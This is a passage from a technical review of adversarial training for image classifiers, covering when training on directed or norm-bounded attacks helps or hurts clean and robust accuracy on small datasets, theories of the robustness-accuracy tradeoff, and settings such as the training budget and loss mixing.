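An attacked input can end up with the wrong label in two ways: the classifier was already wrong about it, or the attack changed the answer. Clarysse and colleagues call the share of inputs whose predicted class an attack can change the susceptibility of the classifier, and they count an input whether or not the original prediction was right. It follows that

$$\text{robust error} \le \text{clean error} + \text{susceptibility}$$

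The two sides can differ because some inputs belong to both groups.

Adversarial training trains the classifier to give the same answer to every altered version of an input, which should lower susceptibility. But a classifier can also become less susceptible by ignoring the signal. If it ignored the signal completely, a directed attack would never change its answer, but half of its answers would be wrong.

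The table splits the error for the two cases above and for a weaker signal, with $r = 6$ and a budget of 2.5. Training and test budgets are equal, and all values use the square-root approximation.

| Case | Training | Clean error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 12, n = 50 | standard | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| r = 12, n = 50 | adversarial | 2% | 31% | 31% |
| r = 12, n = 500 | standard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
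| r = 12, n = 500 | adversarial | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| r = 6, n = 50 | standard | 2% | 37% | 37% |
| r = 6, n = 50 | adversarial | 37% | 21% | 48% |

With the strong signal, nearly all of the harm comes from increased susceptibility. The classifier still gets most clean inputs right, but by a much smaller margin relative to the noise, so the attack succeeds more often. With the weak signal, adversarial training lowers susceptibility from 37% to 21%, as intended, but clean error rises by 35 points and robust error still rises.

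Clarysse and colleagues explain the harm in general as a rise in clean error that outweighs a fall in susceptibility. This explanation fits the weak signal and their image experiments, but not the case of $r = 12$, where both clean error and susceptibility rise.

### Experiments on images

The main experiments use a new version of Waterbirds, a dataset for training networks to tell water birds from land birds. Clarysse and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto random backgrounds. Because they knew which pixels belonged to the bird, they could alter the bird without changing the background. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

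The lighting attack adds the same amount, at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, to every pixel of the bird. Training tried 33 brightness levels for each image and kept the worst, and testing tried 65. Because the attack varies only one number, the measured robust error should be close to the true one, which is rarely the case for norm-bounded attacks.

Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than standard training below about 200 training images, and a lower one above that. With 20 images, increasing the training budget from zero raised robust error, as it did in the linear model. Susceptibility fell slightly, but clean error rose by more. On large training sets, susceptibility fell a lot and clean error rose only a little.

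Motion blur gave the same pattern with an earlier crossover. The attack blurs only the bird, with a filter up to 15 pixels wide. Adversarial training did slightly worse than standard training with 20 images and better with 50. The theorem predicts neither 50 nor 200, so these crossover points apply to two attacks on one dataset and are not a rule for choosing a sample size.

Adversarial training can hurt even when there is enough data for standard training to work well. In the published version of their paper, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) chose sample sizes at which standard training already had a clean error below 10%, and adversarial training still did worse at the smaller sizes. They found the same crossover under the lighting attack with two other pretrained networks, VGG19 and DenseNet-121.

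Early stopping, which ends training when robust error on held-out images is lowest, did not remove the harm. With 20 images and the lighting attack, robust error averaged 33.5% for adversarial training and 29.1% for standard training when both used early stopping, a smaller gap than without it. Deciding when to stop also required extra labelled images, which someone with only 20 images wouldn't have.

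Clarysse and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with a black square of 2 × 2 pixels, covering four of the image's 1,024 pixels, placed wherever it did the most damage. In testing, they tried every position. In training, they used gradients to shortlist a few positions and tried only those, because a full search for every image at every step would have taken too much computation. In the main experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of different sizes, and adversarial training again did worse on small subsets and better on large ones. They also trained four other networks on 500 images, 50 from each class.

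| Network | Clean error, standard → adversarial | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 44% → 52% | 50% → 40% | 64% → 66% |
| ResNet-50 | 45% → 53% | 47% → 45% | 62% → 68% |
| VGG-11 | 40% → 48% | 43% → 34% | 55% → 63% |
| VGG-16 | 41% → 50% | 48% → 42% | 60% → 65% |

All four networks show the weak-signal pattern: susceptibility falls, clean error rises by eight or nine points, and robust error rises by two to eight points. The two-point rise for ResNet-34 is weak evidence by itself, but the agreement among the four networks is stronger. However, every CIFAR-10 run at a given sample size used the same random subset of images, so the repeated runs don't show how much the result depends on which 500 images are used.

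When Clarysse and colleagues strengthened the training attack by lengthening the shortlist of mask positions, again with 500 images, susceptibility fell further but clean error rose by more, so robust error rose. The opposite usually happens with norm-bounded attacks, where training with too weak an attack can leave a network defenceless against a strong one. The result fits the linear model, in which a more exact search hides more of the signal during training.

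In a smaller experiment, Clarysse and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 300 infrared images of two hand gestures, under black-mask attacks of various sizes, and tested it on people who were not in the training set. Robust error rose with the size of the training mask. A linear classifier has one weight per pixel, so they could display the weights as an image and see why. Adversarial training had put more weight on the background and less on the hand.

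### Where adversarial training helps on little data

Clarysse and colleagues did not see this harm when they replaced the directed attacks with norm-bounded ones. They trained a pretrained ResNet-34 on Waterbirds with two very small perturbation budgets, 0.2 in the $\ell_2$ norm and 2/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and measured robust error with AutoAttack. Adversarial training raised clean error but lowered robust error, even with 20 images in the $\ell_2$ case.

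The $\ell_2$ result is more informative than the $\ell_\infty$ result. Under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, every network with standard training had a robust error of 100%, so adversarial training could not have done worse. Under the $\ell_2$ attack, networks with standard training had some robust accuracy, which adversarial training could have lowered but instead raised.

Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when the training set is small. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared standard training with adversarial training against $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, using subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. With few training images, the adversarially trained networks were more accurate on clean test images than the standard ones, mainly on MNIST. As the training set grew, this advantage shrank,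 and then the standard networks became more accurate.

Tsipras and colleagues explain the advantage by comparing adversarial training to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. The attacked copies train the network to ignore small pixel changes. A good digit classifier has to do this anyway, so the copies help when there are few digits to learn from. They suggest that ignoring such changes matters less for photographs, which would explain why the advantage was smaller there.

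*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation in which adversarial training can either help or hurt. The input is a single number $x$, nearly always an integer (0, 1, 2 and so on) and occasionally a point slightly to one side of one. The target is $m$ times the nearest integer, plus noise. The attacker can move an input between an integer and the points just beside it without changing the correct answer. The learner fits a smooth curve with a penalty on its curvature, and error is the squared distance from the target.

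If $m = 1$, the true function is a staircase. A straight line passes through all the integers and is only slightly wrong beside them, so standard training on 40 examples finds something close to a line and predicts well. Adversarial training also has to fit the points beside each integer, which forces the curve to be flat there and steep in between. Such a curve predicts poorly at integers missing from the training set. With more data, fewer integers are missing, and adversarial training eventually has the lower clean error.

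This harm differs from the one Clarysse and colleagues found. In the staircase simulation, adversarial training increased only clean error. Its robust error was lower than that of standard training at every sample size.

If $m = 0$, the correct answer is the same everywhere and only the noise varies. Standard training on a few examples fits a sloped curve that follows the noise. Adversarial training penalizes any slope near a training point, because an attacker can exploit it, so the curve stays flatter and much of the noise cancels out. Adversarial training therefore had lower clean error at every sample size, especially with little data. This benefit depends on the noise, since without it both methods find the correct answer from a single example.

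Raghunathan and colleagues found both patterns on real images. On MNIST, they trained a small network on subsets ranging from 120 images to the full 60,000, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. Adversarial training lowered clean error, most of all on the smallest subsets. On CIFAR-10, with budgets from 1/255 to 4/255, it raised clean error on subsets of 1,250 images or more, but by less as the subsets grew. With only 100 images, it sometimes lowered clean error slightly, which the staircase model does not predict.

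Two groups disagree about whether adversarial training reduces clean accuracy on the full MNIST dataset. Tsipras and colleagues reported 97.37% clean accuracy after adversarial training with a budget of 0.3, compared with 99.31% after standard training. Raghunathan and colleagues found no loss at the same level of robustness. They attribute the difference to their initialisation, which made adversarial training converge faster, and say the other group's network had not finished converging. Both groups found a benefit on small subsets of MNIST, so the dispute doesn't affect that result. But the benefit may not carry over to photographs, because MNIST's pixels are nearly black or white.

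Newer work on small norm-bounded changes has not contradicted these findings. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports experiments with 1,000 to 6,000 MNIST images, 1,000 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 to 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images, under a strong version of PGD. Both clean and robust error fell as the number of images and the signal strength increased, with a fairly sharp transition from failure to success. This matches the roles of $n$ and $r$ in the linear example, but the paper gives accuracies only for adversarial training, so they don't show whether standard training would have done better.

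*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that adversarial training on biomedical images, including the breast ultrasound collection BreastMNIST, traded some clean accuracy for robustness at budgets of both 4/255 and 8/255. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) varied the amount of training data on datasets such as CIFAR-10 and concluded that the amount of data was the main factor in robust performance. They also found that some directions in the data along which images differ only slightly help ordinary classification but are of no use to a robust classifier. A network that stops using these directions loses clean accuracy even when adversarial training succeeds.

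### What separates help from harm

The most important factor is whether the training attack hides the signal or the noise. In the linear example, suppose the training attack could move inputs by up to 3 in any direction except along the first coordinate. It would cut the accidental margin from 4.47 to 1.47 and leave the signal margin at 6. The classifier would then rely mostly on the signal, and its robust error under the directed attack of 4.5 would drop from 2.2% to less than one in a billion. Training on the directed attack itself raised that error to 30.7%.

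An ordinary $\ell_2$ attack, which can move inputs in any direction, lies between these cases. It narrows the margin of every candidate classifier by the same amount, so adversarial training picks the same classifier as standard training. The gains on Waterbirds under small $\ell_2$ attacks must therefore come from something the linear model leaves out.

In the published version of their paper, Clarysse and colleagues suggest that when examples are few, one should avoid training on attacks that remove a lot of class information, even if the model will face exactly those attacks later. They did not test this rule, and it contradicts the usual advice to train on the attack one expects. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) gives it some theoretical support. In that paper's analysis of linear classifiers, defending the non-robust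 features during training helped, and protecting all features equally was also effective. The rule is harder to apply to photographs, since nobody knows in advance which directions in pixel space are noise.

Training on directed attacks can also weaken a model against other attacks. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) study consistent attacks, which they define more strictly as attacks that leave the true score unchanged. In the linear example, these are the attacks that don't change the first coordinate. This definition excludes all the directed attacks above, which reduce the true score without changing the label.

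They prove that a linear model becomes vulnerable to such attacks when it puts a lot of weight on directions unrelated to the signal. In the example with 50 training points, an $\ell_2$ attack of size 2 within the noise coordinates would almost never fool the standard classifier but would fool the adversarially trained one about half the time. Vilucchio and colleagues recommend penalizing the size of the weights, which limits how much the model can rely on irrelevant directions.

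The choice of examples may matter as well as their number. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves, for a simplified data distribution, that adding hard examples to adversarial training raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. More data may therefore help less than expected if most of the new examples are hard.

For small norm-bounded attacks, adversarial training is usually worth using even with few images if the goal is robust accuracy. Standard training often produces almost no robust accuracy, and the main drawback of adversarial training is lower clean accuracy. If the goal is clean accuracy, adversarial training is likely to help only when the training set is very small and the task requires ignoring small pixel changes, as with MNIST digits.

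For attacks that visibly cover, blur or darken the object, adversarial training with a few dozen or a few hundred images may well leave a model less robust to those attacks than standard training would. The number of images at which adversarial training overtakes standard training ranged from under 50 to about 200 on Waterbirds alone, and no known formula predicts it for a new dataset. It is therefore worth training a model each way and comparing their robust errors on held-out images.

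## Is the loss of clean accuracy unavoidable, or does more data remove it?

Against small norm-bounded attacks, the main drawback of adversarial training is lower clean accuracy, though Clarysse and colleagues found that robust error can also rise with directed attacks and few examples. In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues reported that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.2% after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. Both networks classified all their clean training images correctly, and the adversarially trained one did so even under attack. It was therefore flexible enough to fit the training set robustly, and the drop of about eight points comes entirely from mistakes on new images.

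There are two main explanations for this loss. One is that some features that make a classifier accurate are easy to alter, so a robust classifier can't rely on them, no matter how much data it has. The other is that a classifier can be both robust and accurate, but the training set is too small for the learner to find it. More data would remove this second kind of loss.

### Accurate but fragile features

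Tsipras and colleagues use a simple artificial task to prove that adversarial training can cause a loss of clean accuracy that more data doesn't remove. Each input belongs to class $y = +1$ or $y = -1$ and has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones. The strong feature equals $y$ for 95% of inputs and $-y$ for the other 5%. Each weak feature equals $3y/\sqrt{d}$ plus normal noise with standard deviation 1. With $d$ = 10,000, the signal in each weak feature is 0.03, so its sign matches $y$ only 51.2% of the time.

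Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has mean $3/\sqrt{d}$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier that uses only this average has a clean accuracy of $\Phi(3)$, or 99.9%, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

Suppose an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can shift every feature by 0.06, twice the weak mean. The average of the weak features moves to three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(-3)$, or 0.1%. The strong feature is always $+1$ or $-1$, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy, both clean and robust.

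No classifier can combine the advantages of both. Tsipras and colleagues prove that against this attacker, every classifier satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \text{clean error} \;=\; 19 \times \text{clean error}$$

With 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 76%. With 99%, it can be at most 19%.

The factor of 19 arises because attacked inputs of one class can look like clean inputs of the other. The strong feature is right for 95% of the inputs in class $+1$. When one of these is attacked, its weak features have exactly the distribution of class $-1$, so it looks like a clean input of class $-1$ whose strong feature is wrong. Only 5% of the clean inputs in class $-1$ are like this. A classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so classifying more of these clean inputs correctly means misclassifying 19 times as many attacked ones.

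The theorem also covers a classifier that knows the distribution exactly, so more data can't remove the tradeoff. Tsipras and colleagues show that when data are unlimited and the weak features are slightly stronger, standard training of a linear support vector machine gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training finds the robust solution, which has 95% clean and robust accuracy, so clean accuracy still falls.

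The same pattern appears in linear classifiers on MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to features weakly related to the label, whereas adversarial training gave no weight to features below a certain strength. Standard training on the strong features alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker features raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness. This shows that the mechanism operates on real images, but a linear classifier can only add features up, whereas a network might find robust features that are just as informative.

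A more basic objection is that the attack in the artificial task changes which class the evidence supports. For a typical attacked input, someone who knew the distribution exactly would favour the wrong class at odds of more than three million to one. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that attacks on images are meant to be imperceptible. A person is then both accurate and robust, so a classifier with both properties exists.

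Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They point out that people do worse than models on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, a robust classifier could be as accurate as a person and still less accurate than a standard network.

### A loss that comes from finite data

Raghunathan and colleagues show that clean error can rise even when every altered example has the correct label and a perfect robust solution exists. In their example, a regression with three inputs and no noise, the target is $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \theta_3 x_3$ with true weights $(1, 0, 1)$. Many sets of weights fit a small training set exactly, and the learner's inductive bias is to pick the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

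1. The training set has one example, $x = (0, 0, 1)$, with target 1. Standard training finds the weights $(0, 0, 1)$. The third weight is correct, and the other two are zero because nothing in the data requires them.
2. Adversarial training adds an altered version of the example, $(1, 1, 0)$. Its correct target is also 1, so the alteration is consistent. The learner now also needs $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$, and the smallest weights that achieve this are $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}, 1)$.
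3. On new inputs, a mistake in a weight matters in proportion to the average squared size of the corresponding input. Let this be $\lambda_1 = 1$ for the first input and $\lambda_2 = 10$ for the second, and let the inputs be uncorrelated. With learned weights $\hat\theta$, the clean error is

$$\lambda_1(\hat\theta_1 - 1)^2 + \lambda_2(\hat\theta_2 - 0)^2$$

Standard training gives $1 \times 1 + 10 \times 0 = 1$, and adversarial training gives $1 \times 0.25 + 10 \times 0.25 = 2.75$.

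The extra example halved the mistake in the first weight. But the data didn't determine which of the two inputs explained the target, so the learner gave them equal weight. This introduced a mistake in the second weight, where a mistake of the same size adds ten times as much to the error. With $\lambda_2 = 1$, the same example would have lowered the error to 0.5, and with $\lambda_2 = 3$ it would have left the error unchanged.

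Another altered example, $(1, 0, 0)$, also has the correct target 1. Adding it fixes all three weights at their true values and brings the error to zero. The loss therefore came from having too little data for this learner, and robustness itself did not require it.

Their general result has the same structure. Let $v$ be the change in the weights caused by the extra examples, $w$ the mistake that remains afterwards, and $\Sigma$ the matrix of average products of the inputs. Then

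$$\text{standard error} - \text{augmented error} = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v$$

where "augmented" means trained with the extra examples. The term $v^\top \Sigma v$ is never negative and favours the extra examples. The term $2\,w^\top \Sigma v$ can be negative, when the change pushes an important weight away from its true value. In the example, the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, which gives the increase of 1.75.

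Correct extra examples therefore can't raise the clean error if mistakes in all directions matter equally, or if the examples together determine every weight. Raghunathan and colleagues also prove that a large increase in clean error requires the true weights to be considerably larger than the ones standard training finds. The staircase in their 2019 paper meets this condition because it is more complex than a line.

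An experiment on CIFAR-10 tested this account by training a small Wide ResNet on subsets ranging from 1,250 images to the full 50,000. Adversarial training raised clean error at every size, but by less as the training set grew. On the full training set, the accuracies were as follows.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Loss compared with standard training |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 94.63% | – |
| adversarial, ε = 1/255 | 94.15% | 0.48 points |
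| adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 92.69% | 1.94 points |

Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolate that the loss of clean accuracy should disappear with infinite data. The trend fits their explanation, but the loss was still falling at 50,000 images and could level off above zero. They ran only two trials for each training-set size. They also gave clean images half the weight in training, which probably reduced the loss of accuracy. They used small perturbation budgets because the network couldn't fit stronger attacks, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen at the usual budget of 8/255.

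### Are real classes far enough apart?

The finite-data explanation holds only if a classifier that is both robust and accurate exists. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tried to show that one does by measuring how far apart the classes are. For each image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image with a different label in $\ell_\infty$ distance.

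| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness levels in some pixel value, and the attacker can change each value by at most 8.

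If images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class makes no mistakes against any budget below $r$. An alteration smaller than $r$ leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual budget. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent in these tasks.

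However, a finite sample can pass this test even when no robust and accurate classifier exists. For example, among 50,000 inputs from the task that Tsipras and colleagues built, with 10,000 weak features each, the two closest inputs from opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, far above the budget of 0.06. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest difference in any single feature, and with thousands of noisy features, at least one difference is nearly always large.

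Yang and colleagues note that the classes in that task are not separated, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and normally distributed noise can be arbitrarily large. They also acknowledge that their measurements cover only images in the datasets. To conclude that a robust classifier exists for all images of these kinds, they must assume that the samples are representative. The measurements allow this conclusion, but they are weaker evidence for it than the size of the distances suggests.

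Even if the classes are truly separated, a learner still has to find where each one lies. The classifier in the proof is defined using every possible image of each class, but a real learner has only examples. A new photograph of a cat may be closer to a dog in the training set than to any cat in it.

Prach and Lampert prove how large this difficulty can be. In their construction, every input has features that are each $+1$ or $-1$, and a randomly chosen rule assigns a label to each combination. Another feature is tiny, and its sign gives the label. A classifier that uses this sign has 100% clean accuracy. A robust classifier also exists, because inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one $\pm 1$ feature. But an attacker can set the tiny feature to zero, so a robust classifier needs the random rule, which the learner can only memorise.

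For a training set of 50,000, the construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Once the attacker removes the tiny feature, a learner can only guess on the rest, so its average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. A classifier that ignored the tiny feature to become robust would have to guess on clean inputs too. More data would eventually solve the problem, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional feature.

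Prach and Lampert also prove an upper bound on the data needed. If some classifier is robust to $\ell_\infty$ changes of size $\delta$, and each image has $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, then $37\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^d$ training examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy against changes half as large. Copying the label of the nearest training example achieves this. For CIFAR-10, with $\delta = 0.106$ and 3,072 pixel values, the bound has more than 3,000 digits. Photographs are far more regular than a random rule, so the real requirement must be much smaller, but the separation between classes alone gives no useful estimate of it.

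Training experiments by Yang and colleagues point to the same difficulty. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network had 99.8% clean accuracy on training images and 83.5% on test images, a drop of 16 points, compared with 6 points for standard training. Its accuracy under attack fell by 50 points from training to test images. Adversarial training did make the network smoother. Its local Lipschitz constant, averaged over the test images, was 26, compared with 426 after standard training. In these networks, greater smoothness went with worse generalisation, whereas for linear classifiers on well-separated data it goes with a wider margin and better performance on new inputs.

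Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, recovered some of the lost clean accuracy. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. Standard training with dropout reached 96.7% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained network by 1.7 points but slightly lowered its robust accuracy. Dropout added no training data, so some of the original loss must have come from the training method.

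Network size can also matter. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, the larger of two networks had 99.5% clean accuracy after standard training and 99.6% with the strongest TRADES penalty, which also gave it 98.7% robust accuracy. The smaller network's clean accuracy dropped from 99.2% to 97.5%. Adversarial training therefore does not always reduce clean accuracy, at least for an easy task and a moderate budget.

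### When more data makes matters worse

More data can also increase the loss of clean accuracy. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies the difference in clean loss between adversarially trained and standard models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) studies the clean loss of the adversarially trained model itself. Both analyse Gaussian classes with a linear loss, and a single feature is enough to show how the increase arises.

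Multiply the feature by the label, so that it has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for both classes. The learner chooses a weight $w$ between −1 and 1. Its reward on an example is $w$ times the feature times the label, and the loss is minus the reward. If $u$ is the mean measured on the training set, standard training maximises $wu$ and sets $w$ to the sign of $u$. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ lowers the reward by $\varepsilon|w|$, so adversarial training maximises

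$$wu - \varepsilon|w|$$

The best weight is 1 if $u > \varepsilon$, −1 if $u < -\varepsilon$, and 0 in between. Adversarial training thus keeps a feature only if the absolute value of its measured mean exceeds the budget $\varepsilon$.

The measured mean is normally distributed around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The expected reward on clean inputs is therefore

$$\mu\,\big[P(u > \varepsilon) - P(u < -\varepsilon)\big]$$

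With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, this gives the following values.

| Training examples | Reward, standard training | Reward, adversarial, ε = 0.5 | Reward, adversarial, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

A budget of 0.5 is below the feature's true mean, and Chen and colleagues call this the weak adversary regime. More data makes it more certain that the measured mean will exceed the budget, so the reward rises towards its maximum. The gap to standard training first grows, from 0.01 to 0.11 at 16 examples, because standard training learns faster. It then shrinks to zero. Chen and colleagues prove that the gap keeps growing at least until the number of examples reaches

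$$\max\Big\{\tfrac{3}{2},\; 2\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}\Big\}\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\Big)^2$$

This is 6 examples for a budget of 0.5 and 24 for 0.95. As the budget approaches the mean, the growing stage becomes arbitrarily long.

A budget of 1.2 is above the true mean, which puts the learner in the strong adversary regime. With a few examples, noise sometimes lifts the estimated mean above 1.2, and the learner keeps the feature. With 400 examples, the estimate almost always falls below 1.2, and the learner drops the feature. More data therefore improves the estimate but lowers clean performance, because the training objective favors dropping a feature that can't survive the attack.

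Between these cases, Min and colleagues describe a medium regime, where the budget is slightly below the mean. In their theorem, more data first lowers the clean loss, then raises it, then lowers it again. This result depends on a mistake in the formula that both papers use for the best weight. The formula gives a weight of −1 instead of 0 when the measured mean is positive but below the budget. For example, with a measured mean of 0.5 and a budget of 0.95, the training reward under attack is −1.45 for a weight of −1 and 0 for a weight of 0.

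Correcting the formula halves the gap in Chen and colleagues' analysis but doesn't change when the gap grows or shrinks. The medium regime of a single feature disappears, because whenever the budget is below the mean, each additional example makes the learner more likely to keep the feature with the right sign.

The dip can still appear when features have different strengths. In one case, one feature has mean 1 and five have mean 0.5, all with standard deviation 2, and the budget is 0.95. The total expected reward is 0.79 with one example, 1.13 with 4, 0.63 with 100 and 0.84 with 1,600. The first few examples help the learner find the right signs. Further examples lead it to drop the five weaker features, and it needs still more to keep the strong one reliably. The reward then approaches 1, so it never returns to its early peak.

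Min and colleagues also found a medium regime in a simulation that doesn't use the formula. They trained a threshold classifier on one normally distributed feature with mean and standard deviation 1 and counted its errors directly. At budgets up to 0.5, clean error fell as they added examples beyond the first three. Between 0.7 and 1.0, it rose and then fell, and above 1 it kept rising.

They also prove that more data can raise the error rate in an artificial task they call the Manhattan model. Each of $N$ positions along a line has one point of class $+1$ at height $\mu$ and one of class $-1$ at height $-\mu$. The classifier sets a boundary height at each position and leaves it at zero where it has no data. If the budget is below $2\mu$, the clean error is always zero. Above $2\mu$, the classifier can protect a point only by moving the boundary past the other point at that position, which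 it then misclassifies.

With 100 positions, the expected clean error is 0.5% after one example, 32% after 100 and 49% after 400. The rise is steep partly because the boundary in this set-up starts out perfect, so training can only make it worse.

### Why these results differ

The budget explains much of the difference between the theories. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the strong feature has a mean of 0.9 and the weak ones a mean of 0.03, while the budget is 0.06. Keeping only features whose mean exceeds the budget would, with enough data, leave just the strong feature and give a clean accuracy of 95%, as their theorem predicts. The loss is permanent because the most accurate classifier depends on the weak features, whose mean is below the budget (the strong regime).

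In Raghunathan and colleagues' regression, the alterations never change the correct answer, so the true function is already robust and a learner with enough data can find it. They interpret the strong regime as one where the attack is large enough to change the true target. In the Manhattan model, for example, a budget above $2\mu$ lets the attacker push a point from one class past the other class's position. Such results show that more data can't resolve a contradiction in the training objective, but they provide little evidence about attacks that leave the label unchanged.

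The same applies to Chen and colleagues' simulation of linear regression on a single input. With normally distributed inputs, the gap grew with the training set, up to 20 examples, even at a budget of 0.05. But the target is proportional to the input, so every shift of the input changes the correct answer.

The choice of loss affects how large the drop in clean performance looks. In the six-feature example, keeping only the strongest feature instead of all six lowers a classifier's expected reward from 3.5 to 1, but lowers its clean accuracy only from 76% to 69%. The linear-loss curves therefore show which way clean performance can move, but they are a poor guide to how many percentage points a network would lose.

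Chen and colleagues overstate their result when they call the trade-off "provably unavoidable" for existing adversarial training. Under their own theorem, the gap shrinks to zero with unlimited data when the budget is below the mean of every useful feature. For that case, they prove only that the adversarially trained model can't have a lower expected loss than the standard one at any finite sample size. Even this holds only for their classification models and loss, since adversarial training improved clean accuracy on small sets of MNIST digits.

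Their weak regime may also help explain two findings that seem to conflict. Tsipras and colleagues saw the disadvantage in clean accuracy appear as the training set grew, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues saw it shrink. A disadvantage that first grows and then shrinks would be consistent with both findings, although the theory doesn't predict where the peak should be for a network.

Training against some attacks does not lower clean accuracy, even with an ordinary training set. In their 2020 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about a tenth of the image size. For each image, they tried ten random combinations of rotation and shift and used the most damaging one. Clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust accuracy against such changes rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. New photographs show objects at different angles,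 so learning to handle small rotations also helps the model classify clean images. Robustness to invisible pixel changes has no such obvious benefit for photographs.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best available evidence suggests that most of the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable. The top model on the RobustBench leaderboard has clean accuracy only about one point below the leaderboard's standard network, whereas the adversarially trained network in the 2019 comparison was eight points below its standard counterpart. The top model was trained on far more images, and robust self-training on unlabelled images also reduces the loss. However, the top model differs from the older network in more than its data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from data alone.

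Part of the remaining loss could be permanent, because some of the alterations allowed at this budget appear to change the true label. A classifier that must give the same answer for every allowed alteration of an image may then have to misclassify some clean images. But the remaining gap of one percentage point is also small enough to come from differences in architecture or training, and standard networks can improve with more data too. Separating these causes would require training matched standard and robust networks on growing datasets to see whether the gap levels off above zero.

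## How can the balance between clean and robust accuracy be set on a small dataset?

More data may reduce the drop in clean accuracy, but someone with a small, fixed dataset has to decide how much of a drop to accept. Four settings control its size: the perturbation budget used in training, the mix of clean and adversarial loss, the weight of the TRADES penalty, and whether every image gets the same budget. Nearly all the evidence about these settings comes from full-size datasets.

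### The training budget

The training budget ε limits how much the attack can change each training image, and it can be smaller than the budget of later attacks. A small training budget usually preserves clean accuracy, but the model isn't trained against larger changes. With directed attacks and few images, a smaller budget can also lower robust error, so zero (standard training) is worth trying too.

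Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, suggest one reason why large budgets reduce clean accuracy more. Each training step has two gradients, one to lower the loss on clean images and one to lower it on attacked images. Using an approximation for small alterations, they prove that the conflict between the two grows no faster than the square of the budget.

### Mixing the losses, and TRADES

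The simplest way to protect clean accuracy is to train on both versions of each image:

$$\lambda\,L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + (1-\lambda)\,L(\theta, x, y)$$

Setting λ to 0 gives standard training, and 1 gives ordinary adversarial training. In *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025), lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.3% to 87.3%, but lowered its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 44.4% to 40.1%.

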